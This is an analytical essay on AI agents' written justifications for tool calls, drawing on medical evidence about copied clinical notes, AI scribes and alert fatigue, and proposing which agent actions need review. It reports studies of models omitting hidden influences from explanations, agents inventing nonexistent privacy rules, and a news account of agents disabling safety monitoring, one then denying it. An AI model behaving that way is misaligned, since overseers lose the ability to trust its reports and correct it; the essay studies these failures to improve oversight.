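On Friday, the sentence is still specific and medically sensible. But the weekend doctor can't tell when it was written, so "tomorrow" could mean Tuesday or Saturday. The team might have stopped the drug again for a second operation and written the same sentence. The sentence also appears in five notes, which looks like five confirmations even though only Monday's doctor checked it. The medication record would show whether the drug had been stopped again, but the weekend doctor has to doubt the sentence before looking there. The software in San Francisco would have recorded that Friday's sentence was pasted, but it shows this only if the clinician chooses to see it.

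Real notes contain the same kind of error. One from the Portland intensive care unit read "ScVO2 improved today and stopping dobutamine". ScVO2 is a measure of oxygen in the blood, and dobutamine is a drug that supports the heart. The patient's ScVO2 had since fallen, and the patient was back on dobutamine. A Seattle note read "Gen Surg to take to the OR today" a day after the operation.

Grattan and colleagues checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against orders, medication records and test results. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Only 58 errors were statements that had stopped being true, while 320 were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. The reviewer had hidden the typed and templated text, so some of the missing facts may have been elsewhere in the note. The study also gives no comparable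 error rate for typed text. Outdated statements were more common in notes with more copied text and later in a patient's stay, although both correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.15). The other types of error showed no such link.

Payne and colleagues found less cause for concern. A physician reviewed 88 pairs of consecutive notes and judged that the preserved text carried minimal or some risk in 23 of them and major risk in none. This may be partly because patients on an ordinary ward change more slowly than patients in intensive care, and partly because Payne's team checked whether the old text was misleading, a more lenient test than whether it matched every order.

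### What copying costs readers and what it gives them

Steinkamp and colleagues estimate that a doctor seeing ten patients with records of median length would have to review about 85 single-spaced pages, half of them duplicated. They suggest that overworked clinicians may give up on such records and miss information that is hard to find elsewhere, such as the reasons for earlier decisions. Copying also spreads mistakes, and correcting one note leaves the error in the others.

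The evidence that copying harms patients is weaker. Grattan and colleagues cite studies that link heavy duplication to readmissions and to infections caught in hospital. But sicker patients stay longer and have more notes to copy from, so the link could exist even if copying harmed nobody. Neither Portland study measured the effect on patients.

Steinkamp and colleagues partly defend copying. They call it a rational response to software that makes doctors start a new document each time, because copying keeps facts that still matter in one place. Telephone notes have little duplication, but they average only 42 new words, so a reader would have to open about twelve to find 500 new words. In Seattle, residents used notes as reminders to their "future selves", and nurses preferred detailed notes, which helped them talk with families. Staff other than the patient's own physicians opened each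 note about 16 times on average. Repetition can also help a reviewer of agents, who may see a single request without knowing that the user authorized the task an hour earlier.

Copying may not save work. Clinicians tend to think its benefits outweigh its risks, but Grattan and colleagues cite research in clinics where copying did not help doctors finish their records sooner and may have been associated with more work after hours. They also report that bans on copying have not lasted. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer one shared document that staff edit, with a history of changes, so that a fact could stay visible without anyone copying it. Smaller changes can also help. Rule and colleagues describe a multicenter study in which residents wrote shorter and better notes after receiving a standardized template and some training.

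### Notes drafted by AI

An AI scribe drafts the note from the audio of a visit, and the clinician is supposed to correct and sign it. These drafts are the nearest medical equivalent to an agent's justifications, because a model writes the text and a person has to decide whether to trust it.

AI scribes seem to reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments, where clinicians chose when to use the scribe. Copied text appeared in 9.4% of the AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others. This is unsurprising, since the model writes new sentences from each conversation. The researchers did not check whether those sentences were accurate. A program that looks for duplicates would rate the AI drafts as better even if they were no more informative.

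The evidence on note length is mixed. Guo, Hu and Zheng (2025) found that notes at a California health system grew longer after scribes were introduced, although clinicians spent less time writing them. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarizes a later study with the same pattern. But *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe.

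No published work appears to measure whether AI drafts are more alike than human notes. The closest evidence comes from Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Many found the drafts generic. One specialist complained that they "sounded like an internal medicine doctor", and others noted that drafts could reduce a detailed discussion of side effects to a mention of "risks". Another clinician would say "possibly this", and the draft would present it as definite. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) supports this complaint, since clinicians who reworded drafts added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them.

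In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes of their own visits in 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could seriously harm the patient if uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

A study led by the Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with clinicians who wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. The AI notes scored up to 23 points lower on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026), and were especially weak in thoroughness, organization and usefulness (UW Medicine, 2026). Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, with accents, background noise or masks (NEJM Clinician).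 *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found the opposite in 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic, where the AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The AI notes were slightly less accurate but more thorough and better organized. Both results may be right, because clinicians probably take more care when writing for a study than when writing between patients.

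SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an error from Fox and colleagues' test of three commercial scribes. A clinician suggested a thumb splint but then decided on a wrist brace, and one scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. That statement was false from the start, unlike the apixaban sentence, which was true on Monday, and it has no earlier copy for a program to find.

Clinicians do edit the drafts, though often lightly. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians may still have read the drafts they left untouched, since they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted none. They were filling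 gaps, but a clinician who rarely deletes anything will also leave false statements in place.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages and found that most edits dealt with facts. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the passages and symptoms in 30%, while changes of tone or certainty were much rarer. Some clinicians removed symptoms that the draft seemed to have carried over from an earlier context, so outdated statements can survive even when no one copies text. Omissions are harder to catch because, as *For the record* notes, the reader has to notice that something is missing.

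Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes physicians leave unedited, as a sign of whether they still check carefully. Their pilot lasted two months, too short to show whether physicians check less as they get used to the drafts.

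## Predicting what AI agents will write

The doctor in Riyadh who typed "Gjgfh" probably had patients waiting, and the resident in Portland who pasted yesterday's plan had a long note to finish. An agent is in neither position, so predicting what it will write requires working out which causes of poor entries in medicine also apply to a language model.

No published study seems to measure how entries in a justification field change over time in real agent logs. Any forecast must therefore be inferred from the medical experience and from experiments that each test a small part of the forecast.

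### Which causes of decay carry over

| Cause | Clinicians | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | Typing a reason takes time the doctor needs elsewhere | A full sentence costs hardly more than "n/a" |
| Time pressure | Other patients are waiting | No queue, but instructions often allow only a short sentence |
| Repetition | The same doctor sees the same alert for years | Sessions usually start afresh, but earlier entries stay in view within one |
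| Readers | Doctors may learn that nobody checks | The agent normally gets no sign of whether anyone reads |
| Consequences | Rare, though a colleague may ask | None after the session, except through training |

A language model is unlikely to write nonsense, because it builds text from likely continuations, and a random string rarely follows the word "justification". The agent can easily write a plausible sentence, but finding the reason for its action may take more work. For example, it can write that it is removing the branch from the server knowing only the command. To write that pull request 412 merged login-retry, it must first look up the pull request, which takes at least one more tool call. The doctor, by contrast, usually knows the reason already and only has to type it.

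Repetition also affects models differently from people. The Singapore physicians responded to the catheter alert faster as they saw it more often. A model carries nothing from its entries into later sessions unless its maker trains it further or the software saves notes, so if the model, its instructions and the kind of task stay the same, the average entry should be about as good after a year as on the first day. Quality would change in jumps, when the maker releases a new model or rewrites the instructions, as OpenAI did when it turned the Codex justification into a question. A gradual decline is more plausible within a long session, because earlier entries remain in the agent's context, the text the model works from when it writes the next one.

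An agent's justifications can become less useful over time even if their quality stays the same, because the people reviewing them may read less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

An agent faces few consequences for writing a bad justification. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for the right final answer leaves the choice of tools unsupervised, since an agent can make a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Such a reward presumably leaves the justification for the search unsupervised too. The quality of the justification affects the agent's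 success only when approval depends on it, and then the agent is under pressure to be persuasive, which isn't quite the same as being informative.

If this comparison is right, an agent's log should contain few blank or nonsense entries and many that only restate the action. The same sentence patterns should recur across unrelated actions, and phrases from earlier steps should reappear in later steps where they no longer fit. Some reasons should be specific and false.

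### Blank entries and restatements

Models seem to write very little nonsense. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 simulations of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the run. A language model sorted the 14,025 pieces of reasoning written just before early exits by the type of reason given. It placed 98.3% of them in one of seven categories, such as weighing costs and benefits or giving in to a craving. In Riyadh, most of the typed entries were nonsense. The comparison is loose, because the agents were writing their thoughts before acting and not filling in a field for a reviewer, but the gap is very large.

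An agent can leave a justification blank only if the software permits it. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) tests agents in simple games after showing them a demonstration. In its analysis of the logged responses, it counts a response as having a rationale if it contains at least four words besides the action, and it lists responses with no rationale among the main kinds of failure. A required field would prevent these omissions, but an optional one like Claude Code's description would not. Even in a required field, a stock phrase such as "Needed for the task" would pass the four-word test.

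There is good reason to expect restatements, though no direct count of them exists. An agent can always write one, it fits the one-sentence limit, and most of the makers' own sample entries are restatements. They are also likely to be accurate. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied agents playing poker in a simulator that had a correct action for every decision. Wang separated two steps, from the agent's reasoning to its stated decision and from the stated decision to the move. The problem was in the first step, not the second. For Haiku, Anthropic's small model, about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret were decisions that contradicted a rule the agent had just restated, even though it had estimated the inputs correctly. Nearly all of these were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut such mistakes from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

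If other agents behave like this, a reviewer can usually trust an entry's description of the action but should be more careful with its explanation. Unfortunately, the reviewer can already get the description from the command.

### Recurring sentence patterns

A search for repeated words would miss much of the repetition in model text. "Delete merged branches from the server" and "Remove cached files from the disk" share only the words "from the" but have the same grammar. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of repetition in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. Their software labeled each word by its part of speech, so both sentences above would become verb, participle, plural noun, preposition, article, noun. It then listed the 100 most frequent sequences of labels in a collection of texts and counted how many texts contained at least one.

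Among movie review summaries, 95% of those written by models contained at least one six-label pattern, compared with 38% of the human texts. The method always finds 100 patterns, so the difference between models and people matters more than either percentage. In systematic reviews of medical evidence, where people also write to a formula, the difference was only five percentage points (88% for models, 83% for people). Justification fields are formulaic too, so people who had to fill one in thousands of times would probably also settle on a few constructions.

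Shaib and colleagues also traced where the patterns came from, using a model whose training data is public. About three-quarters of the model's patterns appeared in a sample of the text it was first trained on, and it had learned them by the earliest saved stage of training. Making the model's word choice more random barely changed the share of movie summaries with a pattern, which stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%. These models are old, but the finding suggests that an agent will use stock constructions from its first entry, whereas a doctor might take months to settle into them.

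Models also tend toward the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave each of more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

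$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between responses from different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company once produced an identical motto. Pairs of responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

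Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had similarity scores of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The convergence is real, but much smaller than it first looked. In the new experiment, 15 models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their responses. People have also made that comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody has a matching set of human answers, so it isn't clear that people's answers would vary more.

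Schaeffer and colleagues then tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. The responses scored as considerably more varied, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance. Telling an agent to stop repeating itself might likewise give the reviewer justifications with more varied wording but much the same content.

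None of these measures can distinguish useful repetition from boilerplate. "Pull request 412 merged login-retry" and "Pull request 388 merged search-cache" have the same grammar and would probably score as very similar, yet each contains the fact its reviewer needs. An agent that handles two hundred merged branches should give similar reasons for all of them. So although the prediction that patterns will recur is the best supported, it is one of the least informative about whether a field still works.

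### Phrases carried forward

Copied notes became wrong when the facts changed but the sentence stayed the same, and an agent's context can lead to a similar error. Suppose an agent deletes twelve branches in one session and finds that pull requests had merged the first eleven. When it reaches the twelfth, its context contains eleven sentences of the form "Pull request X merged this branch into main". The agent is very likely to write another one, whether or not it has checked.

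The evidence for this is indirect. *V-ICAL Bench* found failures in its game logs where agents relied on the demonstration even though it didn't match their current position, or claimed too early to have reached a particular column. These agents let earlier material in the context override their current situation, though the demonstration was supplied to them and wasn't their own writing. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reports on 1,080 runs in which software watched agents for inefficient habits. Agents repeated calls in only 34 of the runs, but the repetition continued after 84 of the 164 occasions on which the software detected it. These were repeated actions, and the agents may not have repeated their reasons in the same way.

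The marshmallow simulations come closest to showing how reasons change over a run. Agents that gave in during the first six steps most often cited craving (42.6%). Among those that gave in during the last six, 16.0% cited craving, 42.4% weighed costs and benefits, and 19.7% cited fatigue or boredom. A program has no obvious way to get tired or bored, so these reasons probably reflect what a person would write at that stage. The reasons also varied with the role in the prompt. Agents told to act as children mostly cited craving, while those told to act as older people mostly weighed the costs.

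Bogdanov and colleagues also found that 0.8% of early reasons and 2.8% of late ones argued both for waiting and for taking the reward. They link this increase to longer and more elaborate argument, but the correlation is tiny (0.04), and a text with more arguments has more chances to include one from each side. The late reasons also come only from agents that had kept waiting until then, which may differ from those that took the reward early. The simulations therefore show that the reasons in a log can shift with the length of a task, but not that any one agent's reasons got worse.

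### Reasons with false facts

A specific reason can be factually wrong, as when an agent writes that a pull request merged login-retry and none did. Its facts can also be correct even though they aren't why the agent acted. A reviewer mainly needs the facts to be right, while an investigator also needs to know the real cause of the action.

AI agents act on false beliefs often enough to produce many false justifications. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found that 43.9% included at least one tool call based on a mistaken assumption about the environment. The share was 46.6% among failed runs and 32.3% among successful ones. The study did not examine stated reasons, but an agent that honestly reports a mistaken assumption will write a false justification.

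Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested what agents tell users when a tool fails without an error message. Four models, all fairly old by now, handled routine office requests such as looking up a customer's profile. Singh replaced each tool's result with an empty or damaged one that the system marked as successful. The agent reported a technical problem in 43.2% of the valid runs and treated the bad result as real in 56.6%. The second figure includes less serious errors, such as merely telling the user there was no data for that customer, but a reviewer could still act on such a statement. For example, a broken search tool could lead an agent to write "No open pull requests use this branch", which a reviewer could find a persuasive reason to delete the branch.

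An agent invented a rule to explain the failure in only one of 396 runs. Singh then added a line to the instructions asking agents to prioritize privacy and data security, and the number rose to 15 in 380 runs. Some agents told users that privacy protocols prevented them from seeing a patient's allergy history, although no such protocol existed and the tool had returned nothing. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records. The share is only about 4%, but these agents took the wording of their false reasons from their instructions. If the instructions for a justification field mention security policy, some agents could cite a policy that does not exist.

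The required format of a response can also lead a model to make things up. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), one model made up a file name for a tool call when the user hadn't supplied one. The researchers traced this to a line in the instructions that demanded a response with "NO other text". When they removed the line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An agent that doesn't know why it should act might similarly invent a reason if the required justification only has room for one confident sentence.

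### Reasons that leave out the cause

Researchers often use a hint experiment to find out whether a model's stated reason omits something that influenced it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C. Then they ask again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", the wording in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else has changed. The researchers then read the model's explanation. If the model argues for B on scientific grounds and never mentions the professor, its explanation has left out an influence on its answer.

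The same method would work on an agent. One could run the branch cleanup twice, once with a stray file comment that calls login-retry obsolete and once without it. If the agent deletes the branch only when the comment is there, but cites only the pull request in its justification, the justification omits the comment's influence.

The best-known hint experiment, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. By kind of hint, the rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9%).

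Young also compared how often models mentioned the hint in their answers and in the reasoning they write beforehand, which users often don't see. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suspects that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it, but the answers may also omit it because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, the lower figure is the better guide to justification fields, because an agent fills one in much as it writes an answer, with a single sentence written for a reader after any longer reasoning. All the figures are approximate, since three ways of scoring the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

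Omitting an influence from a justification may not be a failure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a model may also mention a hint that had no effect on it. For a reviewer, "Pull request 412 merged login-retry" is a good reason to delete the branch, whatever first drew the agent's attention to it. An omission is dangerous when the missing influence is itself the problem, such as an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page the agent read. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists this among the ways a reasonable-sounding justification can mislead, along with naming a different resource, leaving out an outside destination and understating the risk. It proposes having software check claims in a fixed format instead of trusting the prose.

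Some influences would be hard for anyone to report. Yang and colleagues trained an agent on factual questions, where web search helps, and mathematics problems, where it doesn't. They attached a meaningless tag to the factual questions. Afterward, the agent searched the web on 0.9% of a set of simple mathematics problems without the tag and on 40.1% with it. The effect appeared only for the tool the agent had learned to use well. Nobody asked this agent for its reasons, but it would probably have written something about needing more information. When the researchers penalized unnecessary searches during training, the effect disappeared. The judge that decided which searches were unnecessary based its decisions on the question and the search, not on any explanation.

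Asking the agent afterward may be even less reliable. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then planted a sentence in the model's private reasoning that gave a reason to avoid Einstein. The mild reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and the hostile one was that the model hated humans. The planted sentences cut the share of lists with the expected name by 56 to 93 percentage points. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing.

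| Model | Gave the planted reason, mild version | Gave the planted reason, hostile version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

In the other cases, the models mostly gave a respectable reason, such as wanting to represent a variety of fields. The scoring was strict, so the true rates may be somewhat higher, and a model might treat a planted thought differently from one of its own. But the planted sentence influenced the models in both versions, and they were much less likely to report it when it looked bad, so a justification field would be least reliable for the actions that most need explaining.

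Written reasoning doesn't always affect the outcome. In a case from *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, but its final answer was almost the same as without that premise. Perhaps a planted thought can change a list of great scientists because the question has no fixed answer, while an answer based on a well-known fact stays the same regardless of the reasoning. Similarly, an agent with a strong habit of deleting old branches might delete them whatever it had written about each one.

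Agents have also given false accounts of their own actions outside experiments. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, an ABC News report from October 2026, describes two cases in which the company's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI considered that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. Such a denial is easier to expose than a false motive, because it can be checked against a record of the agent's commands. Penalizing a model in training when a reader objects to its stated reasons is not a safe remedy, since this can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

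An AI agent may not know its own reasons any better than an outsider does. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by editing prompts to find out what caused a model's behavior. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers then trained two small models to predict the effect of such edits, both on their own behavior and on each other's. A model trained on the other's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the other model did. Earlier studies disagree on whether models have any inside knowledge of their own behavior, and larger models might do better. Training models to write full explanations gave mixed results, and the explanations misled capable readers with confident,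 specific claims that were often wrong. On this evidence, an agent's account of why it acted deserves about as much trust as a guess by another model that has read the same transcript.

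## Choosing which actions need a justification

An agent can easily write a reason for every tool call, but somebody has to read the reasons. If most of them restate the action and a few are false, requiring more gives the reviewer more to read and little more information. Hospitals had the same problem with warnings. Staff who get many warnings, or repeated or irrelevant ones, become less attentive to them, an effect usually called alert fatigue.

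In a hospital, the same doctor reads the warning and gives the reason, so fatigue can make both the reading and the reason worse. With AI agents, fatigue mainly affects the reviewer, because the agent writes the justification. The medical evidence is therefore relevant to how many actions a reviewer should be asked to check.

### Overload and desensitization

Researchers explain alert fatigue in two ways. One is overload, in which doctors get more messages than they have time to sort, many of them uninformative, and miss some that matter. The other is desensitization, in which a doctor stops responding to an alert after seeing it many times, even if there are few others. The remedy for overload is to remove poor alerts, and the remedy for desensitization is to retire old ones or change their appearance so that they seem new. If desensitization were the main problem, the designer of an approval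 prompt could help just by rewording it every few months.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for a decline, so the clearest results are about reminders.

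The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference.

The 30% drop compounds with each additional reminder. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With five reminders, the expected acceptance rate is 20% × 0.7 × 0.7, or 9.8%, which is about 0.5 accepted per visit. If the extra reminders cause the drop, then adding more than about three per visit reduces the number that clinicians accept, as well as the share.

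Overload and repeated reminders may not be why clinicians ignore reminders, because the study compared clinicians with one another and did not change what anyone saw. A vaccination reminder probably keeps appearing until someone deals with it, so clinicians who ignore reminders will see more repeats. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this result reflects patients who take many drugs.

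Only six new reminders ran long enough and reached enough clinicians to be tested for desensitization. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a fall, and that may have been because patients got vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The researchers found no evidence of desensitization, but the clinicians were already receiving about 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped paying attention before any of the six appeared.

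Other studies do find a decline. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians who repeatedly saw an alert asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial. Ancker and colleagues report that the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, though some physicians may have run out of suitable patients. In Seoul, Cha and colleagues found that overrides across the whole hospital began trending upward at about month 12, but the number of alerts rose at the same time, so their data can't separate the two explanations. The Singapore physicians dismissed the catheter alert faster and faster, which is further evidence for desensitization.

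Family doctors' descriptions of alert fatigue mostly fit overload. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of their views on alerts and reminders. The doctors complained that there were too many, doubted that they were accurate or relevant, and said that those requiring a response disrupted their work. They also valued alerts as a safeguard against missing something important. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some doctors reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that people are still reading the alerts.

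The evidence for overload is broader, but nobody has ruled out desensitization. A designer doesn't have to choose between them, because sending a reviewer fewer requests, without repeating any, should help with both. Rewording the request helps only with desensitization.

### What happens when hospitals show fewer alerts

Doctors in Riyadh received nearly nine alerts for every ten orders and overrode about 95% of the alerts. In Alsaidan and colleagues' data, they overrode 97.3% of drug interaction alerts. In the Harvard practices, which had pruned their interaction rules, doctors overrode about 60%.

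We can't attribute all of that difference to the pruning. The Harvard figure covers only primary care and leaves out the mildest and most dangerous interactions, while the Riyadh figure covers every interaction alert in two hospitals. Comparing alerts within Riyadh keeps the hospitals and software the same. Doctors there overrode 97.8% of 491,830 dose alerts but only 49.3% of 1,455 alerts about newly recorded allergies. The allergy alerts were much rarer, but their more alarming subject may also explain why doctors overrode fewer of them.

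Pruning did not make the reasons trustworthy either, since the Harvard doctors kept only about a third of their promises to monitor the patient.

Requiring a reason can go wrong even when the software asks rarely and makes the request hard to skip, as it did at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) studied 38,409 of the hospital's alerts for very severe drug interactions, about one for every 110 prescriptions, in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Doctors had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override an alert, and they overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the typed reasons and saw no need to act on 96.8%, so most of the overrides were probably sound.

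Half of the alerts were about two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Taking them together can cause major bleeding. But the software warned whenever a doctor prescribed the second within seven days of the first, even if the patient never took both at once. Doctors often switch patients from one to the other around an operation. When doctors overrode the alert, they usually gave the reason "no concurrent therapy", and it was usually true. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of these alerts and found 88 in which the doctor had given that reason but both drugs were still prescribed. When the pharmacists pointed this out, the doctors accepted their advice every time.

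Van De Sijpe and colleagues regard the 88 cases as a strong sign of alert fatigue. Some doctors may instead have forgotten to stop one drug. Either way, the hospital asked doctors to type a fact that its software could have checked by comparing the dates of two prescriptions. The same check would have removed most of the false alarms.

Cutting alerts by a general label seems to help much less than cutting them by the facts of the case. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports on a medical center that switched off a whole class of interaction alerts. Alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, but acceptance rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%, according to *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022). That review of 60 articles found that doctors who receive more alerts accept fewer of them, though studies of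 how often alerts appear gave contradictory results.

A hospital in Brussels used each patient's potassium level instead. Some pairs of drugs can raise potassium dangerously, and the software had labeled every such pair absolutely contraindicated. After the change, it checked the patient's latest reading and showed the same warning, advised the doctor to monitor potassium, or showed nothing. *Evaluation of context-specific alerts for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* (2019) reports that alerts fell by 92.8% and acceptance rose from 5.7% to 86.5%. Acceptance rose partly because its definition changed. Doctors previously had to give up the combination to accept an alert, but they could accept the new, milder alert by monitoring potassium, which is much easier.

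The rate of dangerously high potassium did not change significantly, but the estimate was so imprecise that the risk could have risen nearly sevenfold or fallen by four-fifths. The paper also cites an earlier study in which showing laboratory values in the alert did not significantly improve doctors' responses in high-risk patients. The potassium reading seems to have been more useful for deciding whether to interrupt the doctor than as information in the alert.

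### A procedure for selecting actions

In the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, a fixed boundary exempted 9,280 of 10,000 actions from review because they stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. These numbers depend on the work and the sandbox settings. The denials are one AI reviewer's decisions, so they aren't a count of harmful actions.

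At ten seconds each, a person would need 27.8 hours to read all 10,000 reasons and two hours to read the 720. Ten seconds is a reasonable guess. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge an alert, with an interquartile range of 4 to 15 seconds.

| Reasons to read | At 4 seconds each | At 10 seconds each | At 15 seconds each |
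|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 11.1 hours | 27.8 hours | 41.7 hours |
| The 720 outside the sandbox | 0.8 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |

The first step is to exclude every action that a fixed boundary can handle. Running the project's tests or editing a file in the agent's own folder needs no justification because it would always be approved. Actions that are always refused, like the most serious interactions in the Harvard software, should have no reason field either. OpenAI advises users whose reviewer sees too many mundane requests to "fix the boundary first", for example by giving the agent a scratch folder or allowing one specific test command.

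A boundary can also be too loose. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so that rule removes most of the protection even though it appears to cover only one tool.

The next step is to rank the remaining actions by reversibility (how easily someone could undo the effect) and reach (how many people and systems the action affects). Both are easier to determine than risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model classify 125 agent actions as three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more, but reversibility at least gives a team factual questions to settle, such as who could restore a deleted branch and how.

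| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | Little or nothing to undo | The agent's folder | Allow and log |
| Delete a temporary build folder | Yes, by building again | The agent's folder | Allow and log |
| Install an unfamiliar package | Only partly, since its code may already have run | The user's machine | Require a reason |
| Delete login-retry from the server | Only if someone has a copy or the last commit's ID | The whole team | Require a reason |
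| Send customer records to a new outside address | No | Every customer listed | Require a reason |
| Switch off security monitoring | Yes, but not the gap in the record | The whole organization | Block |

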